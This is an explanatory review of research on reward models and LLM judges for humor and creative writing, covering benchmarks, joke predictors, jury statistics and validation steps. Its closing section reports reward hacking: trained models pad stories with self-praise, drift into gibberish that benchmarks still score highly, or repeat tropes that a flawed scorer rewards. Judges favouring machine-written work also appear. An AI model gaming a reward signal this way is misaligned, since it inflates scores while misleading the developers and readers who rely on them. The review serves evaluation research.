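A reward model can do well on ordinary tests by spotting errors. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) note that reward models reach 95 percent accuracy on a common test that emphasizes safety, factual errors and following instructions. They built WritingPreferenceBench to see how well these models choose between two texts when neither contains a clear mistake. The benchmark has 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese, from poems and stories to advertisements and product manuals.

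Twenty language models wrote five answers to each assignment. An automatic filter removed the roughly 15 percent of texts that had factual inconsistencies, grammar bad enough to impede understanding, or clear departures from the assignment. Eleven trained annotators then scored texts from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair of texts only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same one, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths did not differ much.

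The texts probably still contain some of the clues that were meant to be removed. The preferred English texts varied in length about three times as much as the rejected ones, so an unusually long text was more likely to be preferred. The typical rejected Chinese text scored 1, a grade the guidelines also gave for awkward wording or writing in the wrong language.

Even so, most models did badly. The averages below are calculated from the published results for each model.

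| Type of model | English: average (range) | Chinese: average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 reward models that output only a score | 52% (47–63%) | 53% (51–56%) |
| 3 reward models that write out reasoning first | 67% (57–82%) | 62% (50–73%) |
| 14 LLM judges | 55% (46–69%) | 52% (42–63%) |

Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly learn to detect errors, and that judging writing may require explicit reasoning. The evidence for the second claim is weak. Their headline figure of 81.8 percent comes from a single model in English. Another model of the same size, which also reasons before it answers, scored 56.8 percent, so reasoning alone can't explain the best model's result. Among the LLM judges, those designed to reason at length did no better than the others, and OpenAI's o3 scored only 48.1 percent in English.

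The results for reward models that output only a score also call for some caution. One of the four was designed for mathematics, so there is little reason to expect it to judge poetry well. Its English results are also identical to another model's in seven of the eight genres, which is almost certainly a copying mistake. The best of the four scored 62.6 percent in English, well above chance for 1,200 pairs. A developer could reasonably conclude that off-the-shelf reward models are poor judges of creative writing, but not that this design can't learn the task. Zhou and colleagues' results on captions suggest that training on the right audience's choices matters more than the design.

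### A predictor with seventeen readable features

Tikhonov and Ivanov built a predictor whose reasons people can inspect. They showed a language model pairs of jokes that people had compared and asked it for 7 to 10 short descriptions of how the jokes in each pair differed. They grouped the several thousand resulting descriptions by similarity, discarded the small groups and merged duplicates, which left 17 features, such as a clear punchline, economy of words, self-deprecation and dark humor.

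To compare two new jokes, a language model rates which one fits each feature better, from 0 if joke B clearly does to 1 if joke A clearly does. In one example, joke A is about someone who knows every digit of pi but forgets the order, and joke B is about a friend whose fear of pi is irrational. Joke A gets 1.0 for natural dialogue, 0.95 for a fresh perspective and 0 for wordplay. A formula then multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. The weights come from people's choices, so the language model describes the jokes without deciding which is funnier.

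They trained the predictor on nine tenths of the comparisons, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until they had tested it on every comparison. It was right 83 percent of the time on jokes ranked by Reddit votes, 64 percent on jokes judged by paid raters, and 77 percent on comparisons by visitors to their website. When the language model scored each joke separately on the 17 features, accuracy fell to 63, 58 and 45 percent. The formula has too few weights to memorize individual jokes, so the predictor must have found regularities in what each audience liked.

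### How a judge can do worse than guessing

On the same three datasets, the language model that picked the better joke without using the features matched people only 41, 32 and 37 percent of the time. Tikhonov and Ivanov don't explain these low rates or say how they handled ties and the order of the jokes.

The model could score below 50 percent without having any preference between the jokes if it sometimes refused to choose and the scoring counted each refusal as a miss. If it guessed at random whenever it did choose, it would have had to leave 18 percent of the Reddit pairs, 36 percent of the paid raters' pairs and 26 percent of the website's pairs undecided to get these results. Those rates are high, though not impossible for a model that often answers that both jokes have strengths. A tendency to pick the first joke would also push the score below 50 percent, but only if people's favorites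 usually came second. Mixed-up labels could also produce these results.

Or the model may really prefer jokes that people like less. Ying and colleagues' results make this more plausible. On English scripts, 13 of their 14 LLM judges agreed with the annotators less than half the time, and three agreed only 17.4 percent of the time. In the "Funny" category, 8 of the 14 fell below 50 percent in English and 12 did in Chinese. That category consists largely of fan fiction, slang and other internet subculture rather than conventional jokes, but the results do show that many models can favor what people like less.

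Reversing the judge's answers would help settle the question. If the judge chose a joke every time and the labels were right, the reversed choices would match people's 59, 68 and 63 percent of the time, which would beat the 17-feature predictor on the paid raters' jokes. If undecided answers caused the low scores, those answers could not be reversed, and accuracy would stay below 50 percent.

### From one audience to another

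Tikhonov and Ivanov also trained the predictor on each dataset and tested it on the other two.

| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on paid raters | Tested on website visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit votes | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Paid raters | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Website visitors | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The predictor trained on Reddit was the most accurate with its own audience and almost useless with the others. The one trained on paid raters had the lowest accuracy with its own audience, but reached 72 percent on Reddit and 66 percent on the website. A developer who compared the two only on their own audiences would have picked the one that transfers worst. Reddit votes also depend on when a joke was posted and how many people saw it, so the Reddit predictor may have learned some patterns that have little to do with humor.

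High accuracy with one audience can still show how much that audience agrees. A program that sees only the jokes can't predict individual choices more often than people side with the majority, so the predictor's 77 percent on the website means that visitors sided with the majority in at least roughly 77 percent of comparisons. That is a lot of agreement for humor, partly because Tikhonov and Ivanov had dropped the cases in which a visitor found both jokes good or both bad, which were probably the hardest to decide. The caption model's 84.7 percent doesn't establish a similar minimum, because its test used the crowd's combined ranking instead of individual choices.

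The three audiences judged different jokes, so the transfer results don't prove that their senses of humor differ. The website's visitors compared one-liners written by AI, while the Reddit jokes came from Reddit users. A clear punchline might separate good jokes from bad ones on Reddit but be useless among AI one-liners that nearly all have one, even if both audiences liked clear punchlines equally. To find out whether the jokes or the audiences caused the poor transfer, researchers would need to show both audiences the same jokes and train a separate predictor on each audience's judgments. If the features had similar weights in both predictors, the difference in jokes caused the poor transfer. If the weights differed, the developer would need judgments from every audience the predictor is meant to serve.

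## Using language models as judges and juries

Taste predictors learn from thousands of human judgments and often work well only for the audience that supplied those judgments. An LLM judge doesn't need this data. A developer tells a general-purpose language model what to look for, shows it jokes or stories, and gets a verdict within seconds. A model jury combines the verdicts of several LLM judges in the hope that their mistakes will offset one another.

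### Asking a model for a verdict

The simplest prompts leave the standard to the model. Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026), in *Cards Against LLMs*, told models they were playing the party game Cards Against Humanity, that profanity was fine, and that they should choose the funniest card. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) told its judge to act as an expert poetry critic and assess craft rather than follow personal taste. Sakabe and colleagues gave their judges the same instructions as their human raters, which were to score each joke from 0 to 4 on six qualities, including novelty, relevance and overall funniness.

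Scores from a model tend to bunch together. In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) had a judge rate jokes on four qualities and combined the results into a score out of 100. About 88 percent of some 12,000 scores were exactly 70, and for 31 percent of the headlines the jokes were based on, every joke got the same score. On a scale from 1 to 20, 83 percent of scores fell between 13 and 16. Ajayi and Mitra switched to comparing jokes in pairs, but their first prompt produced ties about 62 percent of the time. In the final version, the judge gives brief reasons, picks a winner or declares a tie, and tags what worked in the winning joke and what failed in the other, such as a cliché or a weak punchline.

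Models also choose partly by position when comparing options. When Fettach and colleagues showed models the same ten cards in two different orders, DeepSeek's model chose the third card unusually often and Grok the last. A developer can randomize the order, which cancels the bias over many comparisons but leaves individual verdicts unreliable. Alternatively, the developer can ask about each pair in both orders and discard the verdict if the winner changes. This doubles the number of queries, but it discards all the votes of a judge that always picks the first joke, whereas random ordering would keep them as noise.

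Developers usually combine several judges by taking the majority verdict or averaging the scores. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also describes systems in which judges with different personas debate a text before voting. The drawback of debate is that the judges influence one another before they vote, as users of a joke website do when it displays vote counts.

### The original case for juries

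The case for juries dates from April 2024, when the usual judge was GPT-4, which was expensive and tended to favor its own answers. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) replaced it with a jury of three smaller models from different companies: GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Command R, made by their employer, Cohere.

In most of the tests, the models judged whether an answer to a factual question matched a reference answer. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with human annotators and 1 is perfect agreement, the jury scored 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87 on three sets of questions, and GPT-4 scored 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83. The jury's ranking of chatbots also correlated more closely with the public's ranking, at 0.92 compared with 0.82 for GPT-4's. The jury cost about one seventh as much to run as GPT-4.

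Combining judges contributed less to the advantage than those figures suggest. Haiku alone scored 0.75, 0.89 and 0.87, so the jury hardly improved on its best member. GPT-4's score on the first set rose from 0.63 to 0.73 when Verga and colleagues told it not to overthink. The jury did reduce favoritism toward any one model's answers, since each member had only a third of the influence, but that protection fails if all the members favor the same kind of writing.

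### How many judges a jury is worth

Suppose each judge's score for a joke equals the audience's average score plus an error. If each error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, the error in the average of n judges has variance

σ² × (1 + (n−1)ρ)/n

The average of m independent judges has an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judges the jury is worth:

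m = n/(1 + (n−1)ρ)

Five judges with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent judges. As the jury grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so no jury with ρ = 0.5 is equivalent to more than two independent judges.

| Judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

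*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, on items that 100 people had each labeled. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges worth 2.2 independent ones. Majority voting got 72.0 percent of the items right, and the best single judge got 71.8 percent. Nine judges with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have reached about 94 percent. On two other sets of items, the best judge beat the jury by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

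Even when all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. More elaborate vote weighting recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to shared errors, because no weighting can supply information that none of the models has.

Adding more models changed little. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that, by the same measure, a jury of 32 models was worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes. A jury's worth depends partly on its purpose. When the goal was to reproduce the spread of people's labels across the possible answers, the 32 models did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 people chosen at random. The second measure is the better one for a developer who wants to know how an audience will split, because the first counts every minority opinion as a mistake.

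Choosing models that made different errors helped more than adding models. Li and colleagues started with juries of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two members with models whose errors were less similar. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd individually, but they raised the jury's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They also raised its effective size, a measure of how varied the errors were, by 25 to 56 percent.

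These experiments didn't involve humor or art, but model judges can share errors there too. In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025), two scholars scored 150 AI-written poems in the style of the Tang dynasty. They found serious faults of prosody in the poems by Google's Gemma, and the model judges had almost entirely ignored those faults. Classical prosody has rules, so this was a mistake rather than a difference in taste.

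Disagreement within a jury can still help identify verdicts that people are less likely to share. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) used three judges to score analogies and invented combinations of ideas, and one of the researchers rated a sample without seeing the verdicts. The researcher agreed with the majority on 66 percent of the 150 judgments overall, 75 percent of the 96 that were unanimous, and 50 percent of the 54 that were split. A developer could therefore send the split cases to people.

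### Five models play Cards Against Humanity

In Cards Against Humanity, players fill a blank in a prompt card with the punchline card they find funniest. Fettach and colleagues used records from the game's online version, in which a player sees one prompt and ten punchlines. They left out rounds that took less than 10 seconds or more than two minutes, then sampled 4,947 of the rest. Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 each played every round twice, with the cards reshuffled.

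The models picked the same card as the human player 13 to 18 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for random choice. Claude matched people most often and GPT least. Picking whichever card had been most popular in other rounds, regardless of the prompt, would have matched 19 percent of the time, more than any of the models.

The models matched one another much more often, between 21 and 45 percent of the time depending on the pair. A shared tendency to choose certain subjects explains this better than a tendency to choose cards in certain positions, which Fettach and colleagues suggest is partly responsible. The agreement figures compare choices made with the cards in different orders, so two models that both favored the third card would have picked different punchlines. Bodily humor featured in 31 to 40 percent of the cards chosen by every model except GPT, compared with 21 percent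 of people's choices. All five models chose cards about politics or identity less often than people did, perhaps because their safety training discourages such jokes.

The models were also inconsistent. They repeated their choices in only 50 to 63 percent of rounds, partly because the researchers had left some randomness in the models' answers. A simple formula based only on each card's subject and position, not the prompt, predicted between 17 percent (GPT) and 36 percent (Grok) of the choices.

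It is harder to say whether 13 to 18 percent is a bad result, because only one person played each round and nobody knows how often two players would agree. If the favorite card in every round attracted 20 percent of players and the other nine split the rest equally, two players would choose the same card only 11 percent of the time. A model that matched 18 percent of players would then predict players' choices better than another player would. The popularity rule is the more useful comparison because it shows that players' choices have a pattern that a very simple program can find and the models mostly missed.

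The models agreed with each other on choices that people did not share, so combining their votes in a jury would strengthen the preference for bodily humor that most of them had in common. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the percentages may have changed. Fettach and colleagues found no sign that the models matched any demographic group much better than others, but with 824 identifiable players they could have missed modest differences.

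### Credit for novelty, irrelevance and machine jokes

Sakabe and colleagues studied Oogiri, the Japanese game of funny replies. Four people scored every reply, so the study shows more about which jokes the language models overrate. The table gives average funniness out of 4. The irrelevant replies were popular jokes that the researchers had moved to a different prompt.

| Type of reply | People | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
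|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| Human, middling votes | 1.91 | 2.60 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Irrelevant | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |
| Deliberately serious | 0.98 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Written by GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 2.90 | 3.20 | 2.85 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.95 | 3.35 | 2.89 |
| Written by Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 | 2.79 | 3.16 | 2.83 |

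The judges could tell a joke from a serious answer, but they hardly distinguished the best human jokes from the worst. Gemini gave irrelevant replies almost the same score as the most popular relevant ones. For individual replies, the correlation between the judges' scores and people's was only 0.17 to 0.27. The average of four raters is noisy, which lowers the correlation somewhat, but noise can't explain such large differences in averages over 200 prompts.

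People's funniness ratings followed empathy most closely, defined in this study as how easily they could relate to the reply, while the models' ratings followed novelty. One prompt was for a line to say while tearing up a coupon. People preferred "A funeral director shouldn't say things like, 'See you next time!'" to GPT-4.1's joke about zero calories, and found it much easier to relate to. Favoring novelty could also explain why the models gave credit to irrelevant replies, since an answer to a different question is bound to be unexpected.

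All three judges in Sakabe and colleagues' study overrated machine jokes. The researchers describe this as self-preference, but GPT-4.1 and Claude both scored Gemini's jokes above their own, which points to a broader bias toward machine jokes. Mixing judges from different companies wouldn't correct that bias.

The judges ranked the three joke-writing models in the same order as people did: Gemini, then GPT-4.1, then Claude. Averaging a judge's judgments over hundreds of jokes can reveal which system is better even when its judgment of any one joke is nearly worthless. A developer can therefore compare systems with a less accurate judge than they would need to select individual jokes. This works only if the judge's biases affect all the systems equally, which isn't the case when comparing human jokes with machine jokes.

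LLM judges show the same bias when they rate stories. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) collected ratings of 100 human stories and 100 AI stories without revealing who wrote them. People gave the two groups similar average scores for creativity, 3.16 for the human stories and 3.27 for the AI stories, out of 5. The LLM judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story a 5, so its creativity scores can't be used to rank the AI stories. Its surprise scores for the human stories had almost no correlation with readers' scores (0.01).

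### HumorRank and its human check

Ajayi and Mitra used LLM judges to rank nine models on how well they wrote jokes. Each model wrote a joke for each of 700 prompts, and Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, compared every pair of jokes written for the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model turned the results into a ranking, with GPT-5 first. A second judge, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, chose the same winner in 83 percent of the 25,200 comparisons and produced nearly the same ranking. This agreement shows that the ranking is repeatable, but it could come from biases the two judges share.

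To check Llama against human taste, three people judged 90 pairs of reasonably funny jokes. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.33 to 0.45 between any two people and 0.43 to 0.46 between Llama and each person. Llama therefore seemed to agree with people about as much as they agreed with one another. This looks much better than the Oogiri result, though the studies used different judges, languages and measures.

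The agreement may be weaker than an alpha of 0.4 suggests. Ajayi and Mitra calculated alpha from "winner-model labels", which seems to mean the name of the model that wrote the winning joke. Two people who chose winners by flipping coins would disagree on half the pairs. But if nine model names appear equally often, two names picked at random from all the labels would differ 8/9 of the time, so the coin-flippers' alpha would be 1 − 0.5/(8/9), or 0.44. If the labels are model names, then, the people and the judge may have agreed no more often than they would by chance. If the labels only recorded whether the first or second joke won, an alpha of 0.4 would mean they agreed on about 70 percent of pairs.

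A related project supports the less flattering reading. In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) had three people judge 60 pairs of jokes. Llama matched individual votes 52.4 percent of the time and the human consensus on 35 of the 60 pairs (58.3 percent). Random guessing would match the consensus at least that often about one time in eight. Yet alpha for Llama and the three people together was 0.41, far higher than such agreement would produce if the labels recorded only which joke in each pair won.

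HumorGen's rank is also hard to interpret because Llama helped choose its training data. Ajayi and Mitra had two larger models write 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts, in six comic styles such as the cynic and the absurdist. Llama compared the jokes, and they trained HumorGen, a small model, on the ten it ranked highest for each prompt. HumorGen later came third on one of HumorRank's two sets of prompts and fourth on the other, ahead of some much larger models, with Llama again as the main judge. It may have ranked well because its jokes are funnier or because it learned what Llama rewards. Qwen produced a similar ranking, but this is only partly reassuring because the two judges agree so often.

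Ajayi and Mitra tried to exclude judges that favored their own jokes. They rejected GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro because each chose its own jokes 87.5 percent of the time in a small pilot. But a model's preference for its own jokes shows favoritism only when other judges, preferably people, don't share it. The evidence of bias is weak for GPT-5, because Llama also preferred GPT-5's jokes 84 percent of the time on the same kind of prompt. It is stronger for Gemini, whose jokes Llama preferred only 63 percent of the time.

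### What a persona changes

Persona prompting could in principle make a jury more varied without adding models. The evidence conflicts, partly because studies measure different things. Zhou and colleagues found that personas did little to help GPT-4o predict a whole readership's favorite captions, and Sakabe and colleagues cite a study of stand-up comedy that also found no notable benefit. But in *Who Laughs with Whom?*, some personas brought a model closer to particular groups of voters.

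These results are compatible because a persona can move a judge toward one group's taste and away from another's without improving its match with the public as a whole. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) points out that when groups disagree, a judge that matches the overall average may match none of them. A persona should therefore be tested against the group it names. It may still move the judge away from that group's taste, because the model responds to whatever it associates with the description.

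Giving a model a persona can backfire. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) reports that personas moved GPT-4o's judgments of search relevance away from people's on queries that left more room for interpretation. Relevance is more factual than humor, but most questions of taste are at least as open to interpretation as those queries.

Personas also may not produce the disagreement a varied jury needs. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) compared people with models that had been told to judge chatbot answers as particular users. On prompts adapted to those users, the models agreed with each other 100 percent of the time, while people agreed 40 percent of the time. The researchers had chosen cases on which the models largely agreed, so the 100 percent figure overstates how alike the models are, but people still disagreed about those same cases.

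### Seeing the same things and weighing them differently

Judges can disagree because they notice different qualities or weigh the same qualities differently. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes by having 21 models judge 50,013 pairs of AI assistants' answers. Each model chose the better answer and compared the pair on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. The researchers asked every attribute question with the two answers in both orders, which took 182.7 million queries.

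Judges that chose different winners still agreed on 86 percent of the attribute comparisons. This figure excludes two judges with severe position bias and any comparison in which a judge's answer was unclear or changed with the order of the options. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans, though all of them rated the same plan as more specific. The judges agreed less about some attributes that strongly affected the outcome, including factual accuracy, at 64 percent. Differences in perception therefore explain some of the disagreement over winners, but the judges also gave the attributes different weights, and each judge's weights were similar when the researchers estimated them from different halves of the data.

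A developer can keep a judge's descriptions but replace its priorities. Cao and colleagues fit new weights for the 87 attributes using reference choices, some from people and some from AI or benchmark answers. On held-out pairs, the judges' average agreement with the reference choices rose from 66.5 to 72.0 percent, and every judge improved. In a test on three of the data sources, most of the gain came from the first 128 to 256 labels.

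Tikhonov and Ivanov's 17-feature predictor for jokes works in much the same way. A language model describes the jokes, and people's choices determine which features matter. But reweighting can't fix a wrong description. If a judge rates an irrelevant reply as relevant, giving relevance more weight won't help. Fitting every juror to the same audience may also make their remaining errors more alike, since those errors would come mostly from flaws that all their descriptions share.

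### Validating a jury before relying on it

A useful check compares how often the jury agrees with people and how often people agree with one another on the same works. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) did this for AI-written research reports, hiding their sources and randomizing their order. Experts agreed with the LLM judge 68 percent of the time and with each other 58 percent of the time, though with only ten pairs of reports, the first figure could plausibly be from 54 to 80 percent. *SoftmaxGRPO* reports a correlation of 0.74 between its poetry judge and one person's scores for 30 poems, but this comparison isn't possible there without a second human rater.

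A good judge of a crowd's taste should agree with its members more often than they agree with each other, so matching the agreement between two people isn't the highest standard. When an audience splits 60 to 40 over two jokes, two people agree only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of the time, while a judge that always picks the favorite agrees with 60 percent of the audience. A developer can test a jury in six steps.

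1. Recruit people from the intended audience and have at least five of them judge each of about 300 pairs, without knowing who wrote what. The pairs should resemble those the jury will see in use, including close contests between good works and, if relevant, contests between human and machine writing. Set half the pairs aside for the final test.

2. Run each candidate judge on the first half in both orders, and drop judges whose verdicts often change. Add some traps, such as good jokes moved to the wrong prompt, and reject any judge that rewards them.

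3. Choose judges by their agreement with people. The researchers behind *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) picked Claude 3.7 Sonnet over GPT-4o this way, after finding that GPT-4o tended to score machine texts above human ones. The comparison should include simple rules too, such as picking the longer text or the most popular card.

4. For pairs with a clear human majority, record where each judge differs from it and calculate the average correlation between the judges' errors. If five judges turn out to be worth 1.7, try replacing the most similar ones, even with models that are individually weaker. Keep the jury only if it beats its best member by enough to justify the cost.

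5. Test the finished jury once on the pairs set aside. With 150 pairs, a 65 percent match has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. Report results separately for human and machine works and for each audience group that is large enough, because a good average can hide a bias against one of them.

6. Keep collecting some human judgments after the jury is in use, and repeat the test whenever the judges or the models they score change. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) treats persona judges' ratings as useful but biased substitutes for human ratings, and combines them with a limited number of real ones. In the simplest correction of this kind, if a jury gives 10,000 jokes an average of 3.8 but scores a random sample of them 0.6 points higher than people do, the corrected average is 3.2. This corrects the average for the whole collection, but it doesn't make the jury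 any better at choosing between two jokes.

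## What goes wrong when a model is trained to score well

A jury that passes such a test is accurate on ordinary jokes. But a developer who uses it to choose or improve jokes needs it to be accurate on the jokes it rates highest. Some of those jokes are overrated, and the harder the developer pushes for high scores, the more overrated jokes end up at the top. The result is reward hacking, where training raises the score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

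Developers aim for high scores with reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n candidates. Tikhonov and Ivanov used best-of-n selection with jokes.

### How more candidates can make the winner worse

Suppose 80 percent of a model's jokes are ordinary, and people would rate them 5 out of 10. Another 19 percent are good and would get a 7. The last 1 percent end with a sentence about how clever the joke was and would get a 2. A reward model scores the ordinary and good jokes as people would, but gives the self-praising ones a 9.

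This reward model would do very well on an accuracy test, because only about 2 percent of random pairs include a self-praising joke. But such a joke wins whenever it is among the candidates, and the chance that n candidates include at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Candidates | Chance that a self-praising joke wins | Average predicted score of the winner | Average human rating of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
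| 1 | 1% | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 4% | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 10% | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| 50 | 39% | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 63% | 8.3 | 3.8 |

With up to about ten candidates, selection mostly replaces ordinary jokes with good ones. Beyond that, few of the selected jokes are still ordinary, and extra candidates mainly add chances for a self-praising joke to appear. A developer who watched only the predicted score would keep adding candidates because that score keeps rising.

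If the reward model's errors were small and spread evenly across all kinds of jokes, choosing from more candidates would still raise human ratings, though by less than the reward model predicted. Human ratings fall when the model gives its highest scores to jokes people dislike.

Reinforcement learning can find the same mistake with fewer candidates per prompt. In a common version, the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each update favors answers in proportion to how far they score above the group's average. With 16 jokes in a group, about 15 percent of groups would contain a self-praising joke. That joke would typically score 3.4 points above the average, compared with 1.4 for a good joke, so the update would favor it more strongly. Self-praising jokes would then appear in more groups and be favored again in later updates. Over many small updates, reinforcement learning can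 lead the model to jokes it would almost never have written before, which best-of-n can't do because it only chooses among jokes the model already writes.

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model limits the damage. At the optimum, a joke's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(score/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. With β = 1, self-praising jokes would grow from 1 percent of the output to 20 percent, and with β = 0.5 they would reach 73 percent. A heavier penalty also limits how much the share of good jokes can grow.

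### Stories that explain how good they are

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, found something much like the self-praising joke in real training. They worked at Alibaba, mostly with Chinese writing assignments, and trained the same language model in two ways. The first version learned from a reward model that gives each text a single score. The second, Writing-Zero, learned from a pairwise generative judge, a language model that reads two texts, writes criteria and a critique, and then scores each text from 0 to 10.

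With the plain reward model, responses averaged 1,872 in length (the paper doesn't give the unit), compared with 1,292 for Writing-Zero. Explanation, such as justifications of how well the text met the request, made up an average of 417 of that length, compared with 58 for Writing-Zero. It therefore accounts for about 60 percent of the difference in length.

Some of the first version's responses also degenerated into gibberish. Yet that version scored 8.87 on WritingBench, an automated benchmark, higher than any other model in the comparison, including Writing-Zero at 8.29. Jia and colleagues' own evaluation model, trained on human preferences, reversed the order, giving the first version 2.83 and Writing-Zero 3.84.

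The plain reward model was more accurate than the pairwise judge. On two sets of writing comparisons, it agreed with people 64.7 and 62.8 percent of the time, compared with 57.5 and 54.8 percent for the judge. A more accurate scorer can still be worse to train on, because an accuracy test counts every mistake equally, while training pushes a model toward the mistakes that get the highest scores.

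Writing-Zero's method of turning verdicts into rewards may also have helped. For each prompt, the training program picked one of the model's own responses at random as a reference. A response earned +1 if the judge scored it above the reference and −1 otherwise, so a greatly overrated response earned no more than one that narrowly beat the reference. But Jia and colleagues changed the scorer and the training method together, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

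The pairwise judge reduced padding and prevented the collapse into gibberish, but its verdicts on writing were right only 57.5 percent of the time. Taking a majority of eight verdicts on each pair raised that only to 59.2 percent. The judge also favored whichever text came second at first. Further training balanced its choices on average, though Jia and colleagues had to stop it early because it had become too slow.

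The benefit was smaller in human comparisons than in automated scores. Jia and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model that had already learned from example texts, and people compared the results on 166 assignments. They called 120 of them ties, preferred the version trained with the pairwise judge 28 times, and preferred the version trained with the plain reward model 18 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

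Better training data can make a pairwise judge more accurate. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained one on more than 4,000 story pairs compared by professional screenwriters, along with pairs on which several language models agreed. It matched human judgments 68 percent of the time, which still leaves nearly a third of its verdicts for a language model to exploit.

### High marks for literary nonsense

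Christoph Heilig, a German researcher, tested whether LLM judges can recognize prose that sounds literary but makes no sense. OpenAI's GPT models consistently gave such nonsense higher ratings, even with their reasoning features turned on, according to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026). In 2025, Heilig had proposed that similar nonsense appeared in GPT-5's own fiction because OpenAI had optimized the model to write what other language models rate highly, not what people find coherent.

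Other researchers can repeat the ratings, but no set of ratings can establish the explanation, which is a claim about how OpenAI trained GPT-5. The fault could also have come from people's preferences, since human raters who skim may reward a striking metaphor without asking what it means. Or the writing model and the judge may both have learned to favor ornate prose from similar texts, without one having trained the other.

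OpenAI could test the explanation with versions of GPT-5 saved during training. If LLM judges rated each successive version's stories higher while readers rated them lower, that would be strong evidence for it. In Alibaba's experiment, training on a reward model produced gibberish that an automated benchmark rated highly, so such a divergence is at least possible.

### Naming faults as they appear

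A developer who can't list a reward model's mistakes in advance can instead watch for them during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) did this while training a language model to write short stories, using a reward model that had learned from people's preferences between stories. Every five training steps, a second language model, GLM 5.2, read 32 of the stories along with their scores. It looked for faults in the stories that the reward model favored and described each one precisely enough for a third model to check. From then on, a story lost half a point for each listed fault it contained. The program removed faults from the list when they no longer appeared.

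GLM 5.2 named 15 kinds of fault over 200 steps, including these:

| Step | Fault | What happens in the stories |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Pseudo-profound dialogue | Characters trade dramatic lines that contradict or merely repeat one another |
| 15 | Garbled text | Stray foreign characters and broken words interrupt sentences |
| 40 | Cosmic stakes | A sheep turns out to be all that prevents a continent's destruction |
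| 50 | Repeated epilogues | Paragraphs of sentimental reflection follow the natural ending |
| 95 | Instant conversion | A villain or skeptic gives in after one short speech |
| 135 | Hidden heroism | A stranger reveals that the hero's guilty act secretly saved lives |
| 180 | Endless revelations | Each explanation prompts a question that leads to another explanation |

Garbled text is a fault in almost any story, but most of the later entries are ordinary plot devices. A sudden conversion, for example, can work in one story. The reward model kept giving such devices high scores, so they spread across stories.

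When Baldo and colleagues used the reward model without penalties, its scores kept rising while the stories' score on a separate benchmark peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and then fell to 54.8 by the end. By then, almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. This sameness came from a flawed reward model, but an accurate one can also make a model's output more uniform. With penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5, even though the reward model rated the stories lower.

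The penalties reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. They also worked only after a fault had started to spread, because GLM 5.2 had to find the fault in stories for at least two prompts. A penalty for excessive length entered the list at step 25 and again, with a new description, at step 45, so the first version hadn't solved the problem.

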